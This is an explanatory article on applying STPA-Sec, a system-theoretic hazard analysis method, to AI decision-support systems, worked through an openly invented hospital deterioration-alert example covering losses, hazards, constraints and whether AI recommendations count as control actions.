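# STPA-Sec for AI decision-support systems: finding unsafe control actions when nothing has failed

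## What STPA-Sec is and where it comes from

STPA-Sec (System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security) is a method for working out, before anything has gone wrong, how a system could cause harm that its stakeholders will not accept, whether by accident or because somebody intends it. It extends the safety method STPA, and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists aviation, aerospace, cars, railways and defence among the industries that use STPA. An analyst using STPA-Sec starts from the outcomes that nobody wants, rather than from a list of parts that might break or attackers who might get in. The analyst then maps who and what controls the system, and looks for commands and decisions on that map that could lead to those outcomes.

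Teams that build and test AI systems have begun to take an interest in STPA-Sec, since an AI system can meet its specification and still lead someone to a bad decision. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), added wargaming to the method, and a month later the SEI (2026) held a public webcast on STPA for AI. The ideas behind the method, though, come from work on aircraft, spacecraft and chemical plants.

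### From broken parts to control

Nancy Leveson (2026) points out in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that most of the tools engineers use to analyse safety are fifty to seventy years old. These tools are based on the idea that accidents happen through a chain of events, which starts when something breaks or someone makes a mistake and ends in a loss. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their handbook for people starting out with STPA, give the example of a tank. Moisture gets in and corrodes the metal, the weakened tank ruptures under its operating pressure, and the fragments injure people nearby. On this view, an engineer can prevent the injury by breaking the chain at any point, for example by choosing a metal that resists corrosion, making the wall thicker than it needs to be, or putting a barrier between the tank and the staff.

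The picture also lets analysts calculate probabilities. If two safeguards each fail once in a thousand demands, and fail independently, then both fail together once in a million. Fault tree analysis, which works backwards from a loss through the combinations of events that could produce it, relies on this kind of arithmetic. Leveson and Thomas say these calculations hold only if the components operate independently, each behaves the same way when tested alone as it does inside the whole system, there are no feedback loops, and the analyst can examine interactions two at a time and add up the results. The failures must also be random, or there is no probability to calculate.

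Electromechanical equipment came close enough to meeting these conditions, but software does not. A program does not wear out, and two copies with the same mistake will go wrong at the same moment. Writing two different versions, the obvious remedy, can cause problems of its own. In 2004, Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), collected cases of this in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*. One case, taken from NASA, concerns an experimental aircraft that flew with two versions of its control software. Every software problem found in flight testing came from the additional program that managed the two versions, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly.

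She also objected to the chain's effect on accident investigations. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 was approaching Cali, in Colombia. The pilot asked for clearance to use the Rozo approach and then typed the letter R into the flight management system, the computer that handles navigation. R was the symbol for a different radio beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Nobody disputes those two events, but Leveson lists seven candidates for what connects them, including a pilot who did not check the new course, a chart whose label for the beacon differed from the computer's, a display that did not show that the beacon was the wrong one, and the lack of any worldwide standard for navigation databases. Each of the seven fully explains the sequence. An investigator who picks one as "the root cause" has mostly decided where to stop asking, and an inquiry meant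 to find someone to blame usually stops at the pilot.

Leveson's replacement is STAMP, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes, which she later covered at book length in *Engineering a Safer World*. In STAMP, losses come from inadequate control of a system's behaviour. Safety is an emergent property, meaning that it belongs to the whole system and arises from how the parts interact, so nobody can find it by inspecting the parts one by one. Leveson and Thomas illustrate this with air traffic. If every airline chose its own routes and times, each flight might be in perfect order and the sky over Chicago at five in the afternoon would still be chaotic. Air traffic control exists to keep the aircraft apart. STAMP uses "control" broadly, to include interlocks, backup valves, maintenance procedures, insurance, regulation and workplace habits.

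The model still includes component failure, and it treats a chain of events as a special case. A burst valve, for example, is one way a plant can lose control of its pressure. But Leveson now defines risk by how well the controls enforce the limits on a system's behaviour, whereas older tools define it by the probability and severity of failures. Analysts therefore don't have to invent a failure rate for a program or a tired nurse. However, the analysis doesn't produce a number, which someone choosing between two safeguards on a fixed budget may well want.

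STAMP is a set of assumptions about how accidents happen, so analysts also need a procedure for applying it. CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) applies the model to a loss that has already happened. STPA applies it in advance, ideally while the design is still a sketch and easy to change.

### The four steps

For example, a hospital pain pump gives the patient a dose of an opioid whenever the patient presses a button, within limits that staff have programmed.

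The analyst begins by defining losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that the system's stakeholders will not accept. For the pump, Thomas (2020), in *Introduction to STPA*, lists the patient's death or serious injury, as well as unrelieved pain, a leak of private information, and damage to the hospital's finances or reputation. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions, such as a patient with an opioid overdose. STPA separates the two because designers can act on hazards, while a loss may depend on things beyond their control. For example, the operators of a nuclear plant can prevent a release of radioactive material but can't control the wind direction. The analyst then inverts each hazard to get a constraint, a condition that the system or a controller must satisfy to prevent the hazard. Here, the constraint is that the patient must not receive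 an overdose. Leveson and Thomas warn against writing a hazard such as "brake failure", because it names a cause before the analyst has looked for causes.

The second step is to draw the control structure, a map of controllers, controlled processes, control actions and feedback. A controller is a person, organisation or program that issues control actions, the commands or decisions by which it changes the process below it. Feedback is the information the controller gets back about that process. On the ward, the nurse sets the pump's limits, the pump's software releases a dose or withholds it, and the nurse finds out what happened by reading the pump's log and checking on the patient. Every controller also has a process model, which is its working picture of the process it controls. The nurse's process model is a belief about how sedated the patient is, while the software's may be only a few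 stored values, such as the drug's concentration and the time since the last dose. The map shows authority and information flow rather than physical wiring, and it does not assume that commands are obeyed.

In step three, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions (UCAs). A UCA is a control action that leads to a hazard when it is given or withheld in a particular context. The pump is meant to release doses, for example, but releasing one to a patient who is already heavily sedated is a UCA. The method has four categories of UCA, so that the analyst considers actions that are missing or mistimed as well as those that are plainly wrong.

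In the last step, the analyst identifies loss scenarios, which describe what could cause a UCA or cause a control action to be carried out badly. The pump might release that dose because a sensor has failed, or because there is no sensor and the software counts minutes and milligrams without any information about the patient's breathing. A nurse may have entered the wrong concentration, or the software may have correctly refused the dose while a mechanical fault let the drug through. Each scenario suggests a change to the design, the procedure or the training, and the analyst can trace that change back through the UCA and the hazard to the loss it is meant to prevent.

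### What the security version adds

Computer security has its own version of the chain. An attacker gets past a firewall, then past a password, then reaches the data, and the defender tries to guess the route and block it. Young and Leveson (2013) criticized this approach in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, presented at a computer security conference that December. They argued that a threat exploits a vulnerable state, and that something about the system's structure allowed it to get into that state. In their method, a team of security specialists, operators and domain experts starts from the losses, works down to the vulnerable states, and then finds constraints that keep the system out of them. They offered this as an addition to existing security practice.

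The case for this order of work, which the two developed further in 2014, is largely about what a defender can know. Threats are numerous and changing, and the defender has little information about most of them. A defence built around the most sophisticated attacker may not stop an amateur who exploits a careless procedure, or an employee who already has a password. The list of losses is short and fairly stable, and the defender can change the design. The team considers threats late in the analysis, once it knows which commands and decisions would cause the losses.

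STPA-Sec changes little of the STPA procedure. The first step may include losses that a safety engineer would have left out, such as the leak of private information on Thomas's list. Leveson and Thomas state that the second and third steps are the same for safety, security and privacy. In the fourth step, the analyst considers deliberate causes, introduced by an adversary, as well as accidental ones.

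In the pump example, a nurse might mistype the drug's concentration, or somebody on the hospital network might change the stored value on purpose. Both errors get through because of the same design flaw, which is that the pump accepts a new concentration without any independent check. The process model is wrong in the same way in both cases, and the patient gets the same overdose. If the pump compared the value with the pharmacy's record before using it, that would stop the nurse's mistake and might well stop the attack.

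An attacker could also falsify the pharmacy's record, which a tired nurse would not do, so a remedy that prevents the accident may not stop the attack. The claim that accidents and attacks share a flaw therefore seems right as a guide to finding the flaw, but much less reliable for judging how strong the remedy has to be. STPA helps here because it defines a hazard in terms of worst-case conditions, which are more or less what an intelligent opponent tries to arrange.

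### Systems that advise

STPA-Sec is not specific to AI, and AI systems differ in what they control. A decision-support system informs or recommends a decision that a person is meant to make. The pain pump is not one, because it delivers the drug itself, but a screen that recommends a dose to a nurse would be, even if it used the same program. Because the distinction depends on where the output goes, a single model can be part of a system that acts in one hospital and part of a system that advises in another.

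This distinction matters in military policy. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 governs fully and semi-autonomous weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways observe in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it does not cover systems that analyse intelligence, recommend targets or give a commander ranked options, although these are already in use and shape lethal decisions. They regard this as a serious gap. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues report that developers also advertise "decision support" that will both analyse battlefield data and act on it. A product's label is therefore poor evidence of which kind of system it is, and an analyst has to look at what happens after the output appears.

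The definition includes the words "meant to" because a person may have formal authority over a decision but, lacking time or any other source of information, do little more than approve what is on the screen. Leveson describes a similar shift in industrial plants, where operators used to run the equipment directly and now mostly supervise the automation that runs it. Their mistakes are now less often random slips and more often the result of confusion about what state the system is in. She expects AI in process control to make this worse. She gives no data for that forecast, but anyone who knows a process mainly through a machine's output is in the same position as her operators.

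### A military case and a constructed one

Harguess and Ward (2025) applied the method to a system that advises in *Hazard Analysis of Military AI Systems Using STPA-Sec*, a talk given on 4 August 2025 at the security conference BSides Las Vegas. Josh Harguess is the chief technology officer of Fire Mountain Labs, an AI security company, and Chris Ward is its chief executive. They analysed "a representative AI decision-support system integrating generative and predictive components". A predictive component estimates something from data, such as how likely an event is, and a generative one produces new material, such as a paragraph of text. The title refers to military systems, while the abstract also mentions healthcare, transport and finance.

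The public record of the talk appears to consist of that abstract, with no slides or recording. Harguess and Ward give three examples of the problems they found: AI-generated outputs that bypass validation, late feedback when time is short, and interface failures that erode the operator's trust. They trace these to causes such as "model misalignment", a lack of context awareness and missing limits on the AI's autonomy. Model misalignment here means that the model a controller acts on doesn't match the real state or purpose of the process, and doesn't refer to the AI's goals. The remedies they propose include a human on the loop, a person who supervises an automated process and can intervene but does not approve each step. The abstract includes no control structure or table of results. It is good evidence of which problems two practitioners thought worth presenting in a 45-minute slot at BSides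 Las Vegas, but readers can't check how they found them.

Another public case, in slides from the Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC, 2025), covers some of the same topics. It applies STPA to a language model that retrieves documents before it answers. The hazards include poor output that nobody detects, output that the user cannot correct, and a user who relies on the system too much or too little.

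Neither case is public in enough detail to follow from start to finish, so the example here is an invented ward warning system with the same mixture of parts. It warns staff when a hospital patient may be getting dangerously ill. Nurses measure each patient's pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate, temperature and oxygen level and enter the readings in the electronic record, which also receives laboratory results. A predictive model uses these data to score each patient's risk of serious deterioration over the next few hours. When a score passes a threshold set by the hospital's safety team, a language model writes a short summary of the case with a suggested action, such as calling the critical-care team or repeating the readings in an hour. The summary appears on the screen of the clinician, a doctor responsible for the ward. The clinician reads it, examines the patient or the full record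 if there is time, and decides whether to follow the suggestion, do something else or do nothing. Neither model can order a test, change a drug or move a patient, so the clinician has to act for any of these to happen.

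## How a system can cause harm when nothing in it has failed

The ward warning system could harm a patient even when both models, the screens and the network work as their makers specified. Staff might say afterwards that "the AI got it wrong", which can mean a failure, a prediction error, a functional insufficiency or a hazard, and the analysis depends on distinguishing between these.

### Four ways for things to go wrong

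A failure is a departure from specification. If the predictive model is supposed to produce a new score within a minute of each set of readings and its server hangs for an hour, that is a failure. An engineer can establish this by comparing what the server did with what the specification required, without knowing whether any patient was harmed.

A prediction error may not be a failure, because the specification for a predictive model usually allows some errors. If the hospital bought the model on the promise that it would raise an alert for 90% of the patients who go on to deteriorate, the model can miss one of them and still meet its specification. Even several misses may not show that it falls short, because a model that does catch 90% will miss five or more out of 20 deteriorating patients about 4% of the time.

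The term functional insufficiency comes from the car industry. An older series of standards, ISO 26262, deals with faults in a vehicle's electronics and assumes that the intended function is safe. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) wrote a further standard, ISO 21448, for vehicles that can behave dangerously without such a fault, and ISO considers it especially relevant to functions that use machine learning. A functional insufficiency can be a gap in the specification, such as an incomplete rule for how far a car on cruise control must stay behind the car in front. It can also be a limit on what the technology can do, such as the range of a sensor. Neither does harm until a "triggering condition" brings it out. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the system's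 poor perception, and the triggering condition is whatever made that sign look like a vehicle.

The ward system has a gap of this sort. Its specification lists the patient's oxygen level as an input, but not how much extra oxygen the patient is breathing. When a nurse turns up the supply for a struggling patient, the level recovers and the risk score may fall, although the patient is getting sicker. The nurse's correct action is the triggering condition. That term from ISO 21448 applies to hospitals only by analogy, and the standard leaves out cybersecurity threats, which an STPA-Sec analyst has to include.

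Finally, a hazard is a state of the whole system. "A deteriorating patient whom nobody has reviewed in time" is a hazard whether the cause is the hung server, a miss within the allowed rate, the missing oxygen figure or a clinician who is busy in the next room. Any of these can also happen without the hazard if a nurse on an ordinary round notices that the patient looks worse. Counting failures is therefore a poor way to estimate how often the hazard occurs.

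### Where the older methods look

*Safety*, a chapter in a Carnegie Mellon University textbook on software with machine-learned parts, sorts hazard analyses by direction. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works forwards from failures to their effects. On the ward, the analyst lists the parts and the ways each can fail, then asks what would follow if the scoring server stopped, a thermometer read low or the screen froze. A fault tree works backwards from "nobody reviews a deteriorating patient" to causes such as missing readings, a missing score or an alert that never reached the screen.

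Both methods are good at finding broken equipment, but they tend to lead analysts to treat the specified behaviour as safe and search for deviations from it. Leveson and Thomas warn analysts who come to STPA from these methods against doing the same in STPA, because the specified function may itself be unsafe, and automation that works as designed may still confuse its user.

Suppose the model correctly raises an alert for one patient, and the clinician goes to the bedside. Ten minutes later it correctly raises an alert for another patient, who waits an hour because the clinician is still with the first. An FMEA table has no obvious row for this, since every part did its job. The older methods do consider the model's mistakes. *Safety* tells analysts to ask how each model's predictions might be wrong and what hazards could follow, which would bring up misses and false alerts but not the two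 correct alerts. An analyst could add a fault-tree branch for a clinician already occupied with another alert, but would have to think of it unprompted.

### The argument

The claim that meeting specifications does not make a system safe rests on three premises:

1. Every part of a system can meet its specification.
2. A specification covers a part, under the conditions that its writers foresaw.
3. Whether harm follows also depends on how the parts interact and on the circumstances in which people use them.

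**Conclusion:** a system whose parts all meet their specifications can still cause harm.

Few engineers would dispute the first premise for a valve or a thermometer, but its meaning is less clear for machine learning. As *Safety* points out, a learned model has no meaningful functional specification, and there may be no agreed account of a correct output. For the ward's predictive model, "meets its specification" can only mean that it reaches certain rates on a set of test patients. For the language model, it might mean that the summary is short, contains only facts from the record and suggests an action from an approved list. A summary could do all of that and still mislead the clinician, for example by putting the one alarming blood result at the end. The premise still holds, because a specification that covers so little is easier to meet and gives less assurance of safety.

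Leveson and Thomas illustrate the second premise with a landing accident. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft after touchdown but are dangerous in the air, so software blocks them until there are signs that the aircraft has landed, such as weight on the wheels and how fast they are spinning. On a very wet runway, the wheels skimmed over the water and these signs did not appear. The software enforced its rule exactly, although the rule did not fit the conditions. The pilots could not use the reversers, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway into a small hill.

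Their example from the Washington state car ferries illustrates the third premise. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. On a ferry, every parked car moves with its engine off. The devices disabled the rental cars, nobody could drive them ashore, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. The devices worked as their makers intended, and testing them in a car park would not have revealed the problem.

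This conclusion doesn't imply that specifications are useless or that failures are rare. Engineers can also build a safe system from unreliable parts. *Safety* illustrates this with a gas tank, an example borrowed from Leveson. Thicker walls make a rupture less likely, but a rupture that does happen may occur at a higher pressure and do more damage. A valve that releases gas when the pressure rises makes the tank safer even if its walls are thinner. Similarly, a nurse on the ward who checks every patient every few hours makes a mediocre model much less dangerous.

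Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, go further in the case of AI. They argue that harm may come from a system's capabilities rather than any failure, as when a research tool built on a language model gives a malicious user accurate help with a weapon. They want engineers to concentrate on the safe use of AI, with checks outside the model, instead of trying to produce "safe AI". The two-page position paper presents no data, and its advice against working on the models seems stronger than the argument requires. But it does support starting from the ward rather than the model. They note that when a system has a specific purpose, its engineers can identify the possible harms and work out how dependable the system has to be.

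### Did the requirements fail?

A sceptic will say that the requirements failed in each of these cases. The Mars Polar Lander supports this view, because one more requirement might have saved it. Its software had to shut down the descent engines at landing, which it detected through very sensitive sensors on the legs. Those sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. According to Leveson and Thomas, this behaviour was expected but was not in the software requirements. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

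A respectable definition supports the sceptic. In *Dependability and its Threats*, Avizienis, Laprie and Randell count a service failure when a system does not comply with its specification or when the specification "did not adequately describe its function". By that definition, both the lander and the thrust reversers failed.

Much of this dispute is about whether to call a wrong specification a "failure", and a sceptic can reasonably call it one. The problem still has to be found in advance, and testing against the specification can't reveal that the specification is wrong, because the system passes. In its standard for cars, ISO similarly accepts that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, but says they need their own measures.

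The wider definition is also hard to apply before an accident, because judging a specification inadequate requires a standard outside it. The loss provides that standard once an accident has happened, but until then the analyst has to list the hazards, meaning the system states that are unacceptable even if the specification allows them. A sceptic who wants to catch bad requirements early therefore has to do the first step of STPA.

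In some cases, it is also hard to find the faulty requirement. The hospital's safety team knows that a lower alert threshold will catch more deteriorating patients but produce more false alerts. Wherever the team sets it, some patients will be worse off than under a different setting, and rewording the requirement would not remove the trade-off. The sceptic could answer that the hospital should have required more staff, or a second route to a review. That may be right, but "requirements" then means the whole arrangement of people, software and rules on the ward, which is what STPA is designed to examine.

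The objection still has some force against careless use of the phrase "nothing failed", which can excuse people who left out something they knew. Leveson and Thomas avoid this by attributing accidents like the lander's to flaws in the engineering process that produced a flawed design.

### The ward in numbers

These figures, like the ward, are invented. Suppose the model scores 1,000 patients once each, and 20 of them (2%) will deteriorate in the next few hours. The specification requires 90% sensitivity, meaning the model raises an alert for 90% of the patients who will deteriorate, and 90% specificity, meaning it raises no alert for 90% of those who will not. The model achieves both figures exactly.

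| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will deteriorate | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Will not deteriorate | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

Of the 116 alerts, 18 are true, which is about 15.5%. The clinician gets more than five false alerts for every true one, from a model that meets its specification in full and that a salesperson could honestly describe as 90% accurate. (A model that never raised an alert would be 98% accurate here.)

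The share of true alerts is small mainly because few patients on the ward deteriorate. In a unit where 10% of patients deteriorate, the same model would raise 90 true alerts and 90 false ones per 1,000 patients, so half of its alerts would be true. To match that share on the original ward, the model would need a specificity of about 98%. A buyer can't tell from the model's specification alone what share of the alerts staff receive will be true.

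The numbers in the table don't measure how many patients were harmed, or even how many hazards occurred. A nurse may notice both patients the model missed, while some of the 18 true alerts may go unread. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the false ones take up more than 16 hours of clinicians' time across the 1,000 patients. A doctor who has learned that most alerts are false may reasonably put off the next one until after the drug round. Depending on what the staff do, anywhere from none to all 20 of the deteriorating patients could go without a timely review.

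### Step one for the ward

The analyst can now carry out the first step of STPA-Sec. After talking to patients, clinicians and hospital managers, the analyst settles on three losses:

- L-1: harm to a patient
- L-2: disclosure of patient records
- L-3: loss of clinical capacity, meaning staff time, beds and equipment that other patients need

Following the handbook by Leveson and Thomas, the table lists each hazard with the losses it could lead to and the constraint that comes from inverting the hazard.

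| Hazard | Leads to | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| H-1: A deteriorating patient goes unreviewed past the ward's limit | L-1 | SC-1: A clinician must review every deteriorating patient within the ward's limit |
| H-2: A patient gets treatment that their condition does not call for | L-1, L-3 | SC-2: Patients must get only treatment that their condition calls for |
| H-3: Records reach someone not entitled to them | L-2 | SC-3: Records must reach only people entitled to them |

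No hazard in the table refers to a model. "The predictive model misses a patient" would be a cause of H-1, and an analyst who listed it as a hazard would probably study the model and forget the other ways a patient can go unreviewed. "A patient deteriorates" is also unsuitable as a hazard, because the hospital controls the timing of a review but only partly controls illness. The handbook also advises against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard. "The system makes an unsafe recommendation" leaves open what would make a recommendation unsafe, which is what the analyst is trying to specify.

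SC-1 applies even to the two patients whom the model missed, so somebody has to provide a way of finding them that doesn't depend on the model. A hospital might prefer to require that a clinician review every *alert* within the limit, because that is easier to measure, but the ward could then comply fully without anyone looking at those two patients. SC-1 doesn't specify how to find them. Leveson and Thomas recommend leaving the solution open at this stage, since choosing one early can lead people to overlook better ones.

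They also suggest constraints for what should happen once a hazard has occurred. For H-1, staff must find out that a deteriorating patient has gone past the limit and get a clinician to the bedside. This separate requirement is easy to leave out because people who have missed a patient usually don't know they have.

One debatable choice in the table is that no hazard covers the hours clinicians spend on false alerts unless unneeded treatment follows. Those hours are a loss of capacity, but the analysis treats them as a possible cause of H-1, since a clinician who is checking a false alert can't be somewhere else. A hospital that cared about those hours for their own sake would add a fourth hazard. The handbook suggests grouping hazards only when there are more than about seven to ten, so a fourth would add little burden.

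### A hundred recorded incidents

An analyst can compare a list like this with what has happened elsewhere. In a September 2025 slide presentation from the SEI, *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, Walsh and Schulker reviewed 100 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm and near harm from AI.

Walsh and Schulker used an existing classification to choose the 100 incidents, rather than drawing them at random. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains that CSET researchers had already classified more than 200 of the database's incidents. Walsh and Schulker focused on cases in which AI played a meaningful role and a specific person or organisation suffered injury, loss or damage, or came close to it. They included both physical systems, such as vehicles,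 and systems that only produce information.

The 100 incidents involved seven types of loss and 14 types of hazard. The most common losses were death or injury and property damage. These occurred mainly with AI systems that move around, typically because the system did not keep a minimum distance from something, but also with medical decision support. Loss of freedom and loss of income or benefits were also common, mainly with decision-support systems used in social services, courts and workplaces. The usual hazards there were that someone received a sanction or did not receive a benefit.

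Walsh and Schulker conclude that the losses and hazards are not specific to AI, although the unsafe control actions, their causes and the remedies may be. The ward's list fits that pattern, since all three hazards could arise in a hospital without computers. One of the incidents involved a care-management algorithm that gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients. The ward's analyst should therefore also check whether unreviewed patients are spread evenly across groups, which the list doesn't prompt.

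The review is weaker evidence that systems cause harm without failing, because Walsh and Schulker sorted the incidents by loss and hazard, not by whether a part had failed. CSET's summary, *Key Takeaways The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, bears on that question more directly. It draws on the same database and identifies six mechanisms of harm, one of which is AI failure. The others are harm by design, misuse, cyberattacks, failures by the human in the loop, and "integration harm", which CSET also classes as unintentional.

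The 100 cases also cannot show how common any of this is. Walsh, Schulker and Davison (2025) presented the same totals in March 2025, so the data are at least that old, and a year later the database held 1,366 distinct incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The cases also include only incidents that somebody noticed and reported. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) names reporting bias as a key limitation of research that relies on such collections. They probably undercount harm from systems like the ward's. When a driverless car hits a cyclist, people can see that a machine was involved, but when a sick patient dies after a late review, people may attribute the death to the illness and not think to report the software.

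## The control structure: who controls what when the AI only advises

The ward's three constraints don't specify who has to meet them. SC-1 requires a clinician to review every deteriorating patient in time, but other people decide how many clinicians are on duty, set the alert threshold, and should notice if the alerts stop. In the second step of STPA-Sec, the analyst maps these controllers and draws arrows for the connections between them. When the AI only advises, the arrow for its advice is the hardest to label.

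### Drawing the map

The analyst first sets the system boundary. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), a guideline for analysing hazards in AI systems, includes the parts that designers, developers, engineers or automated agents could exercise some control over. This definition permits many boundaries, and the choice often depends on the time available. Thomas, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report*, applied STPA to the software that issues alerts and reminders to clinicians at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). To finish within their research contract, they concentrated on the clinicians, the electronic record, the alerting software and the team that maintains it.

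*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) draws its boundary around the clinician and the AI. It leaves out data quality, algorithm failures and the equipment that acquires the medical images. This let the study focus on how clinicians trust, distrust and misread what the system shows them. On the ward, though, the same boundary would exclude the oxygen figure missing from the scoring model's inputs.

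The ward's analyst therefore includes the vendor and hospital management, but leaves out regulators and the laboratory to keep the map small. That omission could matter. The wider diagram in *STPA Applied to Health Information Systems* (2025) includes certification and naming standards. Although these look remote from the bedside, Thomas and colleagues report near misses at the VA in which a change to an order's name or code stopped an alert from working properly.

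Next, the analyst divides responsibility for each constraint among the controllers. Leveson and Thomas use an aircraft's brakes to show how the rest of the map follows from these responsibilities. The brake control unit is responsible for pulsing the brakes during a skid, so it needs a control action that does so. It also needs to know when the aircraft is skidding, so its process model must include "the aircraft is skidding", and it needs feedback such as wheel speeds to keep that part of the model accurate. An analyst who works in this order can discover that a design lacks a signal it needs, which copying the existing screens and cables would not reveal.

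A controller's vertical position in the diagram shows its authority. Control actions point down, feedback points up, and horizontal arrows can carry other information. Controllers of equal authority sit side by side, and a senior controller may bypass the level below, as when pilots brake by hand instead of through the automation. Labels should be specific, such as "set the alert threshold" instead of "command". The analysis can continue before the diagram is complete, and one controller, one control action and one controlled process are enough to start.

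The control structure maps functions, so it looks quite different from a diagram of the same ward's data. A data-flow diagram would run from the nurse's readings to the record, then to the scoring model, the text generator, the screen and finally the clinician. It would leave out hospital management, because no patient data has to pass through management for an alert to reach the screen. The control structure puts hospital management at the top because management sets the threshold, chooses the staffing and can withdraw the system. A hardware diagram would show whether the scoring model runs in the hospital's basement or in the vendor's data centre, but not who is allowed to change it.

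### Is a recommendation a control action?

Suppose the language model suggests calling the critical-care team. The analyst could label this suggestion a control action, because it is meant to make the clinician do something, or feedback to the clinician, because the clinician makes the decision.

Leveson and Thomas give three signs of control: it involves purposeful decisions to achieve a goal, usually involves supervising whatever is lower in the control structure, and is closely related to authority. Being able to trigger a response is not enough to count as control. A high temperature reading may cause a controller to switch on a fan, but the reading is still feedback. Pilots who declare an emergency oblige air traffic control to respond, but they can't give it orders.

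By these criteria, the suggestion looks like information, because the language model has no authority over the clinician and doesn't supervise anyone. Treating its output as information keeps every treatment decision with a person entitled to make it. It also leads the analyst to useful questions, such as whether the summary is accurate and timely and what else the clinician knows about the patient.

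However, "feedback" doesn't quite describe all of it. The risk score and the summary of blood results are feedback about the patient, although a model has processed both. "Call the critical-care team" is a proposed control action that somebody else would have to carry out, not a description of the patient. If it is information, it belongs with the horizontal arrows.

One argument for calling the suggestion a control action is that STPA does not require control actions to be obeyed. Pilots may disobey air traffic control when safety demands it, and the instruction is still a control action. So the clinician's freedom to refuse the suggestion doesn't rule it out as a control action. The suggestion also serves a goal, which the vendor and the hospital built into the system when they decided what it should recommend.

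*Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022) cites research in which people rated advice from machines as worse than advice from humans, whatever its actual quality, but followed the machines' advice more often. In Chief Healthcare Executive's *Why AI remains a top concern for patient safety*, Marcus Schabacker of ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, says that tools sold as supporting decisions "very quickly become decision-making" when doctors are short of time. This is a concern rather than a measured finding, but the conditions he describes exist on many wards.

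An analyst who classifies the AI's suggestion as information may treat the language model like a thermometer, and never ask who chose the actions it can suggest or what happens when it suggests none. Analysts derive unsafe control actions from the list of control actions, so the suggestion won't have a row in the table of unsafe control actions. The analyst may then attribute every unsafe decision to the clinician. Kroll and Berzins call this position a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Elish's term for when a person takes the blame for a system they had little power to direct.

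An analyst who classifies the language model's advice as a control action will have a row for it in the table of unsafe control actions, but will also have shown the model as controlling the clinician, which reverses their authority. This also makes it easy to forget that the clinician has other sources of information and that ordering a treatment is itself a control action. The analyst is then likely to recommend improving the model's text, even if the clinician needs more time with the patient.

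Leveson and Thomas think that mistakes of this kind usually have little effect on the results. An analyst who labels a control action as feedback will miss it when looking for unsafe control actions, but should find the same scenario in the next step, which covers missing and delayed feedback. This is probably right if the analyst completes all four steps. The mistake may matter more if a team stops at a list of unsafe control actions, or if the label determines who has to fix the problem. "The clinician lacked information" and "the system withheld an alert" may describe the same event, but different people are likely to be asked to fix it depending on which description is used.

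### Three harder cases

The following variations on the ward are constructed, like the ward itself.

Suppose the screen lists all the patients in order of risk and the clinician works down from the top. If the clinician has time for only eight visits, the order determines who gets one, and the ninth patient may go unreviewed (H-1) even if the scores are accurate. An analyst who treats the list as information will check the scores' accuracy and can miss this hazard. Treating "rank the patients" as a control action exposes it, because the analyst then has to ask when the ranking would be harmful. That analyst could still miss that the clinician might read the list as a ranking of how ill the patients are now, when it actually ranks their risk over the next few hours.

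If the screen shows only the top ten items, that cut-off is a control action by whoever chose it, however the analyst labels the list.

Suppose the system schedules another set of readings in an hour by default, unless the clinician cancels within ten minutes. This is a control action, because the readings go ahead even if the clinician never looks at the screen. For this output, the system is no longer only supporting decisions. The clinician's part is now to cancel, so the analysis also needs to include "does not cancel". An analyst who looks only at the system's action will miss that, and may not check whether the screen shows the ten-minute limit.

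When an alert never appears, the clinician has no message to inspect, and an empty screen looks the same whether the patient is well or the model has missed something. *The Deeper Causes Behind Alert Fatigue in Automated Systems* (Thomas, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the VA study. A clinician orders two drugs at once that a patient should not take together. The software checks each new drug against those the patient already takes, but doesn't check the two new ones against each other, so it raises no alert even though it has all the data it needs.

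An analyst who lists "raise an alert" as a control action will find this case routinely, because one of the four categories of UCA is an action not provided. An analyst who starts from the clinician's information can also find it by asking what the clinician would need to know about the two drugs. But that takes more imagination, since the clinician has no reason to think that anything is missing. However, the analyst who concentrates on the software may conclude that a better alert is needed and overlook a pharmacist who could catch the combination without one.

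These cases don't support using one label for every output. It is more useful to ask what happens if the person does nothing. If the output takes effect anyway, as the default does, it is a control action. Otherwise, the analyst can split the output in two. Showing or withholding something is a control action on the screen, and the content shown is information for the person.

In the VA study, Thomas and colleagues split the output in much this way. Their diagram shows two actions of the alerting software, "create alert/warning" and creating a "hard stop" that blocks what a clinician is trying to do. It shows the alerts and recommendations themselves separately, with the medical history, among the things clinicians receive. Hagiwara and colleagues similarly allow for unsafe control actions by either the system or the clinician. Splitting the output adds an arrow to the diagram, but it gives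 the case where the model issues no alert its own row in the analysis and leaves the treatment decision with the clinician.

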